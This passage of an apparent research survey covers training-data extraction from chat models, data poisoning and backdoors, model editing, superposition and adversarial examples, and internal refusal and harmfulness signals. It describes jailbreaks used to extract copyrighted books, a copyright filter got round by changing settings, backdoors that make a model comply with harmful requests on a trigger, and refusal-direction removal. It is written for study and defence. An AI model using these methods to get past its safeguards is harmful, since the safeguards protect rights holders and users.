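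Nasr and colleagues showed this in 2023 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found an unusual type of input that made the model stop responding as a chatbot and produce long stretches of other text. Xiong and colleagues report that this input made the model emit memorised training text up to 150 times as often as in normal use. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues counted only sequences of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection that was probably part of that data. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. They suggested that the input had a similar effect to the marker that separates documents in pretraining, after which a model is likely to begin a memorised text.

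In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They chose 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. They first checked whether the system would continue a sentence or two from the beginning of a book. If it did, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any more of its text.

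Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that automatically tries many variations of a request. For *Harry Potter*, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The paper's statement that Gemini needed no jailbreak applies only to the first stage. A filter against reciting copyrighted text later interrupted Gemini's output, and the researchers changed their settings and instructions to get around it.

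To measure success, they compared the output with the book and counted only long, nearly exact passages in the right order. They joined matching stretches separated by a few words, then discarded anything with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of words left, m, divided by the number of words in the book:

$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

The best runs for the first *Harry Potter* book gave these results:

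| Model | First request | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Refused | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Complied | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Refused | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the book, although even GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words. Extraction failed at the first stage with every model for one romance novel and for a novel published on 31 July 2025, which served as a control because it was too recent to be in the training data.

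Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each system and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text, so the table does not rank the companies' safeguards or how much each model has memorised. They also did not know for certain what the models' training data contained. They inferred that the books were in it from the length of the matches, which makes coincidence extremely unlikely.

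GPT-4.1 recited most of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, then generated a statement that the chapter had ended and refused to continue. It may still have memorised more of the book. Its refusals were inconsistent, and it sometimes fulfilled a request it had refused a little earlier. In another experiment, the researchers prompted the model afresh with the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, which could bring out memorised text the main test had missed.

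The researchers informed the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, but the paper reports no fixes. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though the paper does not attribute this to the findings. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some systems.

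### Where memorised text is stored

Much of the work on factual recall looks at what happens at the name of the fact's subject. A memorised paragraph has no equivalent position, because the model must get every token right in turn. Recitation also seems to need a fairly exact cue. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped tokens in the prefixes of about 10,000 passages and gave the altered prefixes to Pythia models. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the original. The score fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by 0.01 for non-memorised ones. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, since the non-memorised passages started with low scores and could not fall far.

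Two studies from 2024 gave different accounts of where recitation happens. Stoehr and colleagues studied the small model GPT-Neo 125M and found that memorised paragraphs produced larger gradients in the lower layers. (A gradient measures how strongly the model's loss on a text responds to small changes in the model's weights.) They also found an attention head in a low layer that focuses on rare tokens and seemed important for recitation. Huang and colleagues found a more distributed process, in which certain tokens in the prefix act as triggers. The model's vectors at these positions contain information about a few key tokens of the suffix, and the model fills in the rest with its general ability to predict language. In this account, the paragraph is not stored in any single place, and it would be hard to remove without affecting that general ability.

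Part of the disagreement may come from treating different kinds of text as one. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) separate passages that a model can largely guess from the prefix, for example because they repeat a pattern, from passages that it must recall. They trained image-recognition networks to sort Pythia's attention patterns into guessed, recalled and non-memorised text. The networks achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of at least 89% for each group. Guessed passages depended most on attention in lower layers, and recalled passages on attention between neighbouring tokens in the last layers. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the texts used by Stoehr and colleagues were computer code, which is often predictable. This could explain why the earlier study emphasised lower layers. However, Dentan and colleagues did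 not disable any attention to see whether recitation stopped, and they left out the feed-forward layers.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, intervened in GPT-Neo 125M to find out whether it uses the same parts to start a recitation and to continue it. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recites perfectly and shortened each prefix until the model no longer followed the original. At that point, the choice of one token determines whether the model recites the passage or writes something new.

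To study the decision to start, they compared such a prefix with a similar but non-memorised text in which the model does choose the token in question. To study continuation, they compared two versions of the same prefix, one followed by the memorised token and the other by the token the model preferred. They then used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the connections that mattered most. The circuit for starting had 141 connections, or 0.43% of those in the model, and the circuit for continuing had 14.

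Disrupting the starting circuit also stopped recitations already under way. The model chose the memorised token in about 13% of cases, down from 97%, which was as low as when the researchers replaced the whole input. Inducing recitation worked much less well. The starting circuit's 14 connections reproduced only 41% of the full effect on the decision to start, and a larger continuing circuit of 141 connections reproduced 73%. Disrupting the starting circuit also blocked recitation of computer code and web pages, but neither circuit was good at making the model recite where it otherwise would not.

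Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger controls whether the model uses memorised text, while the text itself is spread widely through the model. If so, interfering with the trigger would be easier than erasing the text. The evidence is still thin. The circuits worked when the researchers replaced activations with values from carefully matched texts, but not when they used zeros or averages. Many of the example passages are also short, almost identically worded biographies of athletes, so the circuits may partly reflect a predictable template.

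Eichin and colleagues (September 2026) approached the question through training. They studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared two kinds of memorised passages, "recited" ones with more than five copies in the training data and "recollected" ones with five or fewer. Each training step changes the weights, and the change has several sources, such as the passage itself, the other texts in the batch, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly. The contribution of one source to the change in the model's loss on a passage is

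$$I=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

where u is this source's part of the update, which the training algorithm subtracts from the weights, and Φ is the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged over the step. If the two vectors point in similar directions, the cosine is positive, the loss falls and the passage becomes more likely. If they point in opposite directions, the model partly forgets the passage.

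In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine between a passage and its own contribution was 0.3–0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for unmemorised ones. Other training text worked against the recited passages but hardly affected the recollected ones. This would explain why some passages need many copies to be memorised, since the model has to keep relearning what other text overwrites. Within the first 10,000 steps, less than a tenth of the training, the model already predicted over 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages correctly.

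The formula can also be split by layer. The influence was spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers and, by type of component, in the feed-forward layers. To test whether the most influential weights mattered, Eichin and colleagues set them to zero, except for those in the input embeddings. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing far less than 0.1% of the weights stopped all recitation of the sampled passages and barely affected predictions on other text.

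However, most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers, and in models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. This head is unlikely to contain all the passages. It more likely connects the prefix with text stored elsewhere, much as recalling a fact may depend on a layer that does not store it. The experiment also used only 64 memorised passages per model, and it used those same passages to help choose which weights to zero. It had to simulate the training steps because the saved Pythia checkpoints lack some information about training.

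### What storage explains about leakage

Storage explains leakage more directly than it explains the other security failures considered here. A model can assemble a harmful answer from general knowledge or from material in the prompt, but it cannot work out 6,000 consecutive words of a novel. If the prompt contains only the opening sentence, the rest must come from the weights. The control tests support this, since models did not recite original passages from books that were too recent to be in their training data. The argument holds whether the text is stored in one layer or spread over many.

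A chat model does not always emit text it has stored. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled the same request, and the input used by Nasr and colleagues made ChatGPT produce text that it rarely produced in normal use. Later training had therefore made recitation less likely without erasing the text. Xiong and colleagues describe similar evidence from a 2024 study, in which a small amount of targeted fine-tuning made models leak more sensitive information from pretraining.

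No one knows how much of the difference between commercial models comes from chat and safety training. Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the models from before this training, so they could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had memorised less of *Harry Potter* than Claude or only refused more often. Finding out would require running Cooper and colleagues' probability-based test on the same model before and after the training.

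The distinction also affects which remedies can work. Removing duplicates before training reduces what the model stores, so it still helps if someone obtains the weights. Refusals and output filters leave the stored text in place and protect it only while the developer controls access to the model. They may not settle the copyright question either. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that both memorised works inside a model and the model's outputs can infringe copyright. The case was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper.

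## Poisoned data and shared neurons: whether storage itself creates weaknesses

Models memorise text that developers train them on, such as novels, but the training algorithm does not check who wrote a text or why. An outsider who gets documents into the training data can therefore plant an association on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Someone with access to the weights can plant an association directly, by model editing. Superposition could create a weakness even in a model that nobody has tampered with. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features overlap, and attackers might be able to exploit that overlap.

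### How many documents an attacker needs

Much pretraining data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of this data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

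The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones in this half saw far more clean text. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that many tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, because they could measure it without further training.

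To measure the trigger's effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without it and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is high when the tokens of a text are improbable, as they are in gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant a noticeable loss of quality.

A hundred poisoned documents did not reliably backdoor any model, but 250 did so at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest.

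This need not conflict with the experiments on invented biographies, in which useless text greatly reduced the number of rare facts a model could store. Those experiments measured a model's total capacity, and a link between one trigger phrase and gibberish takes up very little of it. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it should do little to weaken the link. Souly and colleagues did not test either explanation.

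The researchers also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by further training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The model did not switch languages when given a similar phrase instead of the trigger. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned and clean examples had been mixed.

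In a third experiment, closer to a real safety failure, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent. Results were similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker would need access to the developer's fine-tuning data, for example through a contractor, and the researchers note that the feasibility of such access is less well studied.

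None of this shows that a few hundred web pages can make a commercial chatbot unsafe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. They trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that earlier work found it harder to create backdoors that bypass safety guardrails than ones that produce gibberish.

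Anthropic also argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers' main difficulty was already getting particular documents into a training set, and they have to choose those documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Defenders have this advantage only if they inspect both. A filter that ignores anything below a certain percentage of the data would miss 250 documents.

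### False medical claims in the training data

A fixed number of poisoned documents may be enough to implant a trigger that appears nowhere else in the training data, but not to teach a model a false medical claim, because the clean text usually contains the correct version.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency, describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues. They simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the model's output. This is about six times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment, but still far too small for a developer to find by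 reading samples of the data.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, reports that the study's corrupted models could still perform well on common benchmarks. It recommends testing models directly for misinformation and comparing their answers with biomedical knowledge bases. Ordinary questions can expose false claims this way, but they would not reliably expose a backdoor because they may never contain its trigger. Carew, a physician who commented on the study, considers its use of only one training dataset a significant limitation.

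The same review argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk for deployed medical tools than poisoning. Prompt injection does not change the model's weights, so cleaner training data would not prevent it.

### False facts edited into the weights

Model editing lets an attacker choose the exact fact to change. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) describes two main risks, inserting misinformation and inserting bias, and notes that edited models could spread through communities that share open models.

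Han, Nebelung and colleagues (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024) tested 1,025 false biomedical facts. They changed about 1.1% of a model's weights, which made the false answer more probable and the correct one less probable, even when they reworded the prompt. They also edited Llama 3 8B with false statements related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and its answers changed in 36% of cases. The wrong information persisted through a conversation, even after unrelated questions.

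Han and colleagues conclude that the model incorporates the false fact into its general knowledge, but some of their evidence supports a weaker claim. For example, after an edit that presented aspirin as a cancer treatment, the model wrote more about genes, cells and chemotherapy. The model could have drawn inferences from the new fact, or this could be the overfitting that Ye and colleagues measured, in which an inserted answer also appears in responses to other questions about the same subject.

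Han and colleagues describe these edits as hard to detect because the model's perplexity on ordinary text did not change. But perplexity is an average over a lot of text, so it is unlikely to reveal a change to a single fact. Inspecting the weights is more promising, because the edits were rank-one, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* uses the trace that such edits leave to find the edited layer. Comparing the model file with the original release would also reveal the change, although this is less informative if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model since.

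Editing can also weaken refusal. Han and colleagues raised the attack success rate against the chat version of Llama 3 from 2% to 58% on a standard set of harmful requests. Their edit targeted the model's willingness to answer and added no hazardous information, so any hazardous information in the answers must already have been in the weights. The success rate does not measure how accurate the answers were. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of model editing, cites a similar result in which inserting one unethical answer led to more unethical answers on other topics.

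An attacker who can rewrite the weights could also replace the whole model, so the basic weakness is write access. The way models store facts makes such an attack more precise. In tests by Han and colleagues, a rank-one edit changed the intended answer more reliably than fine-tuning the same part of the model, and disturbed unrelated answers less.

### Three features in two dimensions

Unlike poisoning and editing, which require somebody to change what the model learned, superposition would be a weakness even in an untouched model. It concerns the activations more than the weights.

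Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features, "piano", "snow" and "tax". Each has a direction of length 1:

$$v_{\text{piano}}=(1,\,0),\quad v_{\text{snow}}=(0.6,\,0.8),\quad v_{\text{tax}}=(0.6,\,-0.8)$$

The layer's vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength a of its feature in the text. To read off feature j, a later layer takes the product of h and vⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

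$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the true strength of the feature. The second is interference from the others, which depends on how much their directions overlap. "Piano" overlaps with each of the other two by 0.6, and "snow" and "tax" overlap by 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. This gives the following readings:

| Text about | Vector h | "Piano" | "Snow" | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
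| Piano | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Snow | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Tax | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.28 | 1 |
| Snow and tax | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If the later layer ignores every reading below 0.9, it gets the first three texts right, but for the last it detects a piano and misses both actual subjects. A strong "piano" signal would produce the same vector, (1.2, 0), so no later computation at this position can correct the mistake from this vector alone. With a third neuron, the features could have perpendicular directions. All overlaps would then be zero, and the readings for the last text would be 0, 1 and 1.

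Superposition is useful because most features are absent from most texts, so harmful combinations of features are rare, but an attacker can search for them. In a larger layer, the changes the attacker needs may also be very small. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, increasing each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading.

The cause is overlap between the features' directions, and features can share neurons without their directions overlapping. For example, two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) each use both neurons, but their overlap is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. So finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things doesn't by itself establish superposition.

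### Evidence from toy models

Researchers first studied this weakness as a possible cause of adversarial examples, inputs with changes that people barely notice but that make a neural network fail. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. When features were rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions. As they did so, their vulnerability to small input changes more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that there were compelling explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve superposition.

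Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often features were active and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition. Vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the number of features. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from attacked inputs, made the networks more robust and reduced superposition.

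Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could test only whether more robust models had less of it. They measured it indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, objects that they did not rule out other causes of the smaller errors. It also cites a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that used a different measure and found that the number of features can increase as a model becomes more robust.

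*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the toy-model result. Elimadi gave a network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting he tested, leaving fewer features to share the space. The design made this outcome likely, because a strong feature had 30 times the amplitude of a weak one and, under the paper's settings, the attack could change an input by several times a weak feature's maximum value. Elimadi also chose the range of settings in which adversarial training consistently removed more features.

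His explanation also weakens part of the case that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. If adversarial training removes fragile features, that removal may make the network more robust, and superposition may fall only as a side effect. Experiments that change superposition directly provide better evidence that it matters.

### Tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues changed it by adjusting the width of a layer. Their artificial task required a network to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour, after squeezing the input through a narrow layer. For a linear network of this kind, they could calculate the best possible attack. To make the network choose class k instead of class j, the change δ to the input should satisfy

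$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and the vectors w are the directions from which the network reads the classes. Inputs for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference wₖ − wⱼ take part in the attack, even if that class has nothing to do with j or k.

A standard attack algorithm that did not use this formula found almost the same changes (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction). When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own perpendicular direction, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks that arranged features similarly. The success rate on a second network was 5% when the training data did not determine the arrangement, and 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

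They then trained vision transformers, image classifiers that use attention, and inserted a narrow layer before the output. For each attack, they compared its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect that the overlaps predicted. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes:

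| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The prediction works best in a classifier that few people would use. With ten dimensions for ten classes, overlap explains little about the attacks, yet *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that robustness stayed low and roughly the same across the widths. If overlap between classes were the main weakness, the classifier should have been much more robust with the widest layer. Overlap in earlier layers might still have contributed, but Stevinson and colleagues did not measure it in these comparisons.

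They did find that overlap can matter without an artificially narrow layer. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions a classifier effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

### Rival accounts of adversarial examples

The main rival explanation, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that a small change can destroy. In their best-known experiment, they altered images so that a classifier mistook them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier still did well on unaltered images, so the alterations must have contained useful patterns.

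Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack on overlapping features also contains traces of useful computations, which is possible, but they did not test it. Both accounts also predict that robust models will be less accurate, because the model loses either useful but fragile patterns or some of the features it could otherwise represent. The known loss of accuracy from adversarial training is therefore consistent with both accounts.

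Other theories attribute adversarial examples to small changes adding up in largely linear networks, or to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Stevinson and colleagues see their account as complementary to these. In their view, the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the ones that matter for a decision, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

### From images to jailbreaks

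Some overlap in language models is unavoidable. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers but must score a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so the directions it uses to score them can't all be perpendicular. It is less clear whether overlap is unavoidable in the middle layers, because nobody has a complete list of the features they represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2021 finding that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction share recognisable patterns about as often as the texts that most strongly activate a trained neuron. Interpreting individual neurons is therefore a poor way to count features.

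Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images because an image attack can change thousands of pixels by tiny amounts, whereas someone writing a prompt has to choose whole tokens. Automated jailbreaks that search for meaningless strings of characters most closely resemble adversarial images, and interference could plausibly explain why those strings work. It is a weaker explanation for harmful requests presented as educational questions. The educational framing has an ordinary meaning that bears on whether the model should answer, so it may succeed without interference.

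The experiments on superposition and robustness described above all used toy networks or image classifiers. To test the idea on jailbreaks, researchers would have to measure how far unrelated features in a chat model overlap with the signals that control refusal. They would then have to use these overlaps to predict which strings suppress refusal, and do so better than with randomly chosen directions. They would also have to reduce the overlap without changing anything else and see whether the attack stops working, which Gorton and Lewis could not do even in an image classifier.

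## Internal signals of harmfulness and refusal, and what jailbreaks do to them

To test how an attack disrupts refusal, whether through overlapping features or otherwise, researchers must first know which activations influence refusal. In chat models, they have found some directions in the activations that track whether a request is harmful and others that affect whether the model refuses. They can then compare a plain request with a disguised version to check whether the attack removes the signal of harm or only weakens the refusal.

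### Computing a direction and testing it

The usual method is called difference-in-means. Researchers take prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers, record the activations h at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{refused}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{answered}]$$

Let r̂ be the same direction scaled to length 1. The product h·r̂ then measures how strongly a new prompt activates the direction. Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Researchers either add it with some strength α or remove it from the activations:

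$$h_{\text{added}}=h+\alpha r,\qquad h_{\text{removed}}=h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Suppose the average is (4, 2) for refused prompts and (1, −2) for answered ones. The direction r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with h = (2, 1) has a refusal signal of 2. Adding r once gives (5, 5) and raises the signal to 7. Removing the direction from h instead gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the signal to 0.

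The direction influences refusal if adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not explain the mechanism, because steering may change several features at once or work through a route that the model does not normally use. If the refused prompts used to find the direction are all harmful and the answered ones all harmless, the direction may represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

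### One refusal direction, then several

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the direction that best controlled refusal, searching across layers and the tokens after the user's request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that removing this direction from the weights made models answer harmful requests without degrading their other abilities. Arditi and colleagues also studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an algorithm optimises to make a model comply. These suffixes suppressed the refusal direction and redirected attention in heads that contribute to it, as Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) report in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. Superposition could produce this effect, but so could any other process that draws attention away from the harmful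 words.

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction has not held up well. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found multiple independent refusal directions and used optimisation to find a whole subspace. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes this subspace as better suited to controlling refusal. The existence of several directions is compatible with the earlier result, because a direction that can switch refusal off need not be the only one that contributes to it. Similarly, in model editing, an edit could control an answer from a layer that had not stored the fact.

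### Safety in the first few tokens of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) proposes that safety training mainly affects how a reply begins. Each new token depends partly on the reply so far, so a reply that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. Training can therefore succeed on ordinary requests by changing little more than the opening. If the reply to a harmful request opens without a refusal, the training may do little to stop the model from completing it.

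Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, give evidence that an opening refusal can be superficial. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a code-writing model, on harmful examples about cyberattacks. They then gave it 110 harmful requests and grouped these by the probability that the model assigned to beginning with a refusal:

| Probability of an opening refusal | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
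|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

The table shows that the first token can be a poor measure of whether a model refuses. Harmful fine-tuning had already damaged this model, so we can't infer from the table how often an intact chat model behaves like this.

Tian and colleagues used the result to design a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. During fine-tuning, one part of the training objective preserves the original model's probabilities for the first token of a reply, and another trains the model on complete refusals. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 model-benchmark pairs. It reduced the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning.

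### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the internal signals of harmfulness and refusal in three chat models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software puts a set of markers, called the chat template, around a user's request, and the last marker comes just before the model's reply. The researchers first left out the markers after the request. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models therefore seemed to form much of the refusal signal while processing those markers.

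This suggested comparing the activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. Attention gives both positions access to the full request. Zhao and colleagues computed an average vector μ for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. For any other request, they measured which average its activations resembled more:

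$$s=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

The model's mistakes can show whether the score at a position tracks harm or refusal, because in these cases the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one. Llama 3, for example, refused a harmless question about the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company. This question should score like the answered harmless requests if the score tracks harm, and like the refused harmful ones if it tracks refusal.

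At the end of the request, the scores mostly followed harm in all three models. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it answered resembled other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, the scores followed refusal instead. This pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring positions, but the last token of the request was the only one where the scores followed harm for both kinds of mistake in every model.

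They then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of answered requests −0.14. The low similarity between the two directions is weak evidence by itself, because they come from different tokens and could differ for that reason.

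Adding either direction could also produce refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 9 made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. These results are consistent with the idea that recognising harm contributes to refusal but is not always enough to cause it. They do not show that the two directions have different meanings.

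### A task that reverses the answers

To separate the meanings, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. It was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A direction that represents harm should push the reply towards "Certainly", and one that represents refusal should push it towards "No".

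| Request and normal reply | Change to the activations | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, "No" | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless, "No" | Add the refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful, "Certainly" | Subtract the refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

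These results for Qwen2 held with other wordings of the question, and Llama 3 behaved similarly. They are stronger evidence than the cosine similarity because they rule out that both directions simply make a model refuse. The harmfulness direction changed the reply to match a different judgement of the request, even when that reply was the opposite of a refusal.

The comparison is not quite even, however. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole prompt. They also had to adapt the question to each model, because the models sometimes answered the original request instead.

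The harmfulness signal also seems to be more specific to the type of harm than the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the harmfulness directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. In the reversed task, subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model reply "No" to all harmful requests in that category. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect, but subtracting the one for political campaigning made the model reply "No" to only 32% of these requests.

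### Which signal a jailbreak weakens

Zhao and colleagues measured both signals in three kinds of jailbreaks: adversarial suffixes, fixed templates into which an attacker inserts a request, and persuasive rewording. With suffixes and templates, the refusal signal was generally low but the harmfulness signal often stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal.

The exact shares come from Latent Guard, a detector that they built from the harmfulness signal. It averages the score at the end of the request over all layers and flags the request if the result is positive. The table shows how often it flagged harmful requests that the model had answered:

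| Harmful requests that the model answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| In a jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| With persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Without a jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

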